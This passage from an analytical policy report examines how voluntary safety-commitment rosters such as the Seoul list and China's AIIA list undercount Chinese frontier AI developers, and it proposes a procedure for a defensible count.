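Capable models now need much less compute, a deeper problem that better estimates would not solve. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and its two versions score 122 and 126 on the Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10^24, a fifth as much, and scores 146. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 with a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Both newer models would fall below a compute threshold that GPT-4 meets.

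Z.ai trained GLM-4 in early 2024 with an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and GLM-4.7 in late 2025 with an estimated 4.4 × 10^24, so by these estimates only the older, much weaker model meets the threshold. The Epoch AI data have no compute estimates for the newer GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen 3.6 Max, so an analyst could not apply the threshold to the best Chinese models of spring 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, which would add Alibaba to the three companies in the table, but it labels that estimate speculative.

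A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as large training runs become ordinary. Epoch AI concludes in its work on future model counts that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. One alternative is a relative definition, such as the one in Epoch AI's database, under which a model is "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at release. That keeps the number small, but it would exclude efficient developers even more thoroughly than a fixed threshold does.

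Compute is still useful for spotting developers that the other lists omit. Huawei appears on none of them, but its one very large training run is a good reason to look at it more closely.

### China's share

The share of developers missing from the Seoul list varies widely by country, so the list can misstate China's share of frontier developers as well as the total. If it had missed a third of developers in every country, its total would be too low but China's share would be correct.

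The 33 models on Epoch AI's compute list come from 12 developers, nine of them outside China. The Seoul list includes eight of those nine (all but Saudi Aramco) but only one of the three Chinese developers. It also includes all five Western developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, but only one of the three Chinese ones. The July 2026 edition also graded Mistral AI, a Seoul signatory. Adding Mistral AI raises Seoul's coverage from six of eight developers to seven of nine, but its coverage of Chinese developers stays at one of three, so a high overall figure can hide a low one for China.

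| Measure | Chinese | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul list, May 2024 | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Seoul list, since February 2025 | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Developers with a model of 10^25 FLOP or more, mid-2025 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Developers graded on safety, December 2025 | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Developers on the December 2026 benchmark chart | 8 | 18 | 44% |
| Seoul and AIIA lists merged | 17 | 34 | 50% |

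The independent lists vary a good deal, partly because the compiler of a short list may deliberately include companies from several countries. All of them still give China a share well above Seoul's figure and below that of the merged list, which overstates China's share by adding a pledge that only Chinese companies signed. Counts of models give a similar range. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, so China has 38% of the two countries' total, compared with 21% (three of 14) of the American and Chinese names on the Seoul list. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, using a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, attributes about a quarter of the world's known large models to China, and that share is growing.

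The gaps also distort the ranking of countries. When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it described the signatories as spanning the globe, including China and the Middle East. The original list had two companies each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates and one from China. A reader who treated it as a full count of frontier developers would have ranked China behind both countries the year before DeepSeek released R1.

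### Market concentration

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small companies scores close to zero. Nobody publishes reliable shares for all nine Chinese developers, but invented shares can show how the choice of roster affects the score.

If the nine had equal shares, the true score would be about 1,110. An analyst who relied only on the Seoul roster would count just Z.ai and MiniMax, assign each half the market, and get 5,000, making the market seem far more concentrated than it is.

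A Seoul-only count can also produce a score that is too low, so it isn't a safe upper limit. If one company missing from the roster had 80% of the market and the other eight had 2.5% each, the true score would be 6,450. The analyst would still see two equal companies and calculate 5,000.

Companies missing from the lists can matter a great deal to competition, as Moonshot AI shows. According to Fortune (2026), its launch of Kimi K3 sent a publicly traded Chinese rival's shares down 40% in two days. Its next model, K3.1 Pro, cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly matched it on Moonshot AI's own benchmarks (Willison, 2026). A study of price competition limited to signatories of either list would omit Moonshot AI.

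### New entrants

A roster records when a company signed, which can be long after it started training models. On 7 February 2025, the number of Chinese developers on the Seoul list rose from one to three. MLex correctly described this as an increase in the number of Chinese companies represented, but neither newcomer was a new developer, since both had signed the AIIA commitments about six weeks earlier. The list then shows no new signatories for at least 16 months, and it can't show exits because it has no procedure for removing companies.

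Chinese companies did enter the field in that time. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry building their own language models. The three appear to be the phone-maker Xiaomi, the food-delivery company Meituan and the games company miHoYo.

Meituan has the best-documented claim. Fortune reported in July 2026 that its LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, performed as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. That is a lag of about five months, shorter than the average for the best Chinese models. Meituan also claimed to have trained it entirely on Chinese-made chips. If independent tests confirm the model's performance, Meituan has as good a case as several of the nine.

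It is not on the Seoul list, among the AIIA's first 17, or on any of the five reference lists. Adding it to SemiAnalysis's list of nine would reduce Seoul's coverage to two of ten and the AIIA's to seven of ten. Reference lists miss new entrants too, but their compilers can add a company as soon as it releases a strong model, without waiting for it to sign a commitment.

### What rosters are good for

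Rosters were meant to record who has publicly accepted which duties, and they are still better evidence of that than any benchmark. A benchmark score can't show that Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework and DeepSeek didn't.

The rosters are also public and dated, and the Seoul page records when the British government added names. Two people counting the Seoul signatories as of a given day should get the same answer, though they may reasonably disagree on the number of frontier developers. A journalist can also ask a signatory a year later for the document it promised. The AIIA roster is less useful for these purposes because CAICT has published a new total without the new names.

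A roster can help with a census only as a source of candidates. In December 2024, few people outside China would have listed DeepSeek among the leading developers, but the AIIA roster included it two days before the company announced V3. An analyst who had looked up all 17 signatories would have found DeepSeek early, which would have justified the time also spent on Megvii and China Telecom.

### A procedure for a defensible count

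1. **Choose a date.** Use the models available on that date and the rosters as they stood then. Comparing a 2024 roster with 2026 models mixes up a refusal to sign with a company's later growth.
2. **Choose the unit.** Treat companies as one developer if the same management decides what they train and release. Shared investors are not enough.
3. **Write down the cut-off before looking at names.** "Within eight months of the best model on a stated index" is a usable rule. "Leading" is not. The choice matters enormously: on Epoch AI's data, China's number through 2025 is zero if only companies that have held the top position count.
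4. **Decide what counts as training.** Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese labs at first built on top of Meta's open models. A company that only adapts somebody else's model should not count as a frontier developer, however well the result performs.
5. **Collect candidates widely.** Use several independent lists, Chinese-language leaderboards, news of entrants and the rosters themselves. Being on a roster gets a company looked at and nothing more.
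6. **Judge candidates mainly by measured capability.** Prefer tests that the developer did not run, and use more than one index. Compute can flag a company that the benchmarks have missed, but low or undisclosed compute should not exclude anyone.
7. **Report a range.** Separate the companies that clearly pass from those with incomplete or conflicting evidence, and name both groups so that readers can apply their own standard.
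8. **Add the signatures last.** Give each roster its own column, with the date of signing, and write "unknown" where the organiser has not published the names. Then calculate coverage and precision.
9. **Repeat it at least twice a year.** MiniMax's M4 shows how much a single release can change.

With a cut-off of about eight months, five Chinese companies had a good claim to be frontier developers in early December 2026: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Six more are borderline. Baidu, ByteDance, StepFun and Tencent are on SemiAnalysis's list but have weaker evidence of being near the world's frontier, Meituan needs independent testing, and Huawei qualifies only by compute. China therefore had between five and 11 frontier developers. The Seoul roster includes two of them on either count. The AIIA's first list includes four of the five and eight of the 11, and the five names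 that CAICT has not published could raise both figures.
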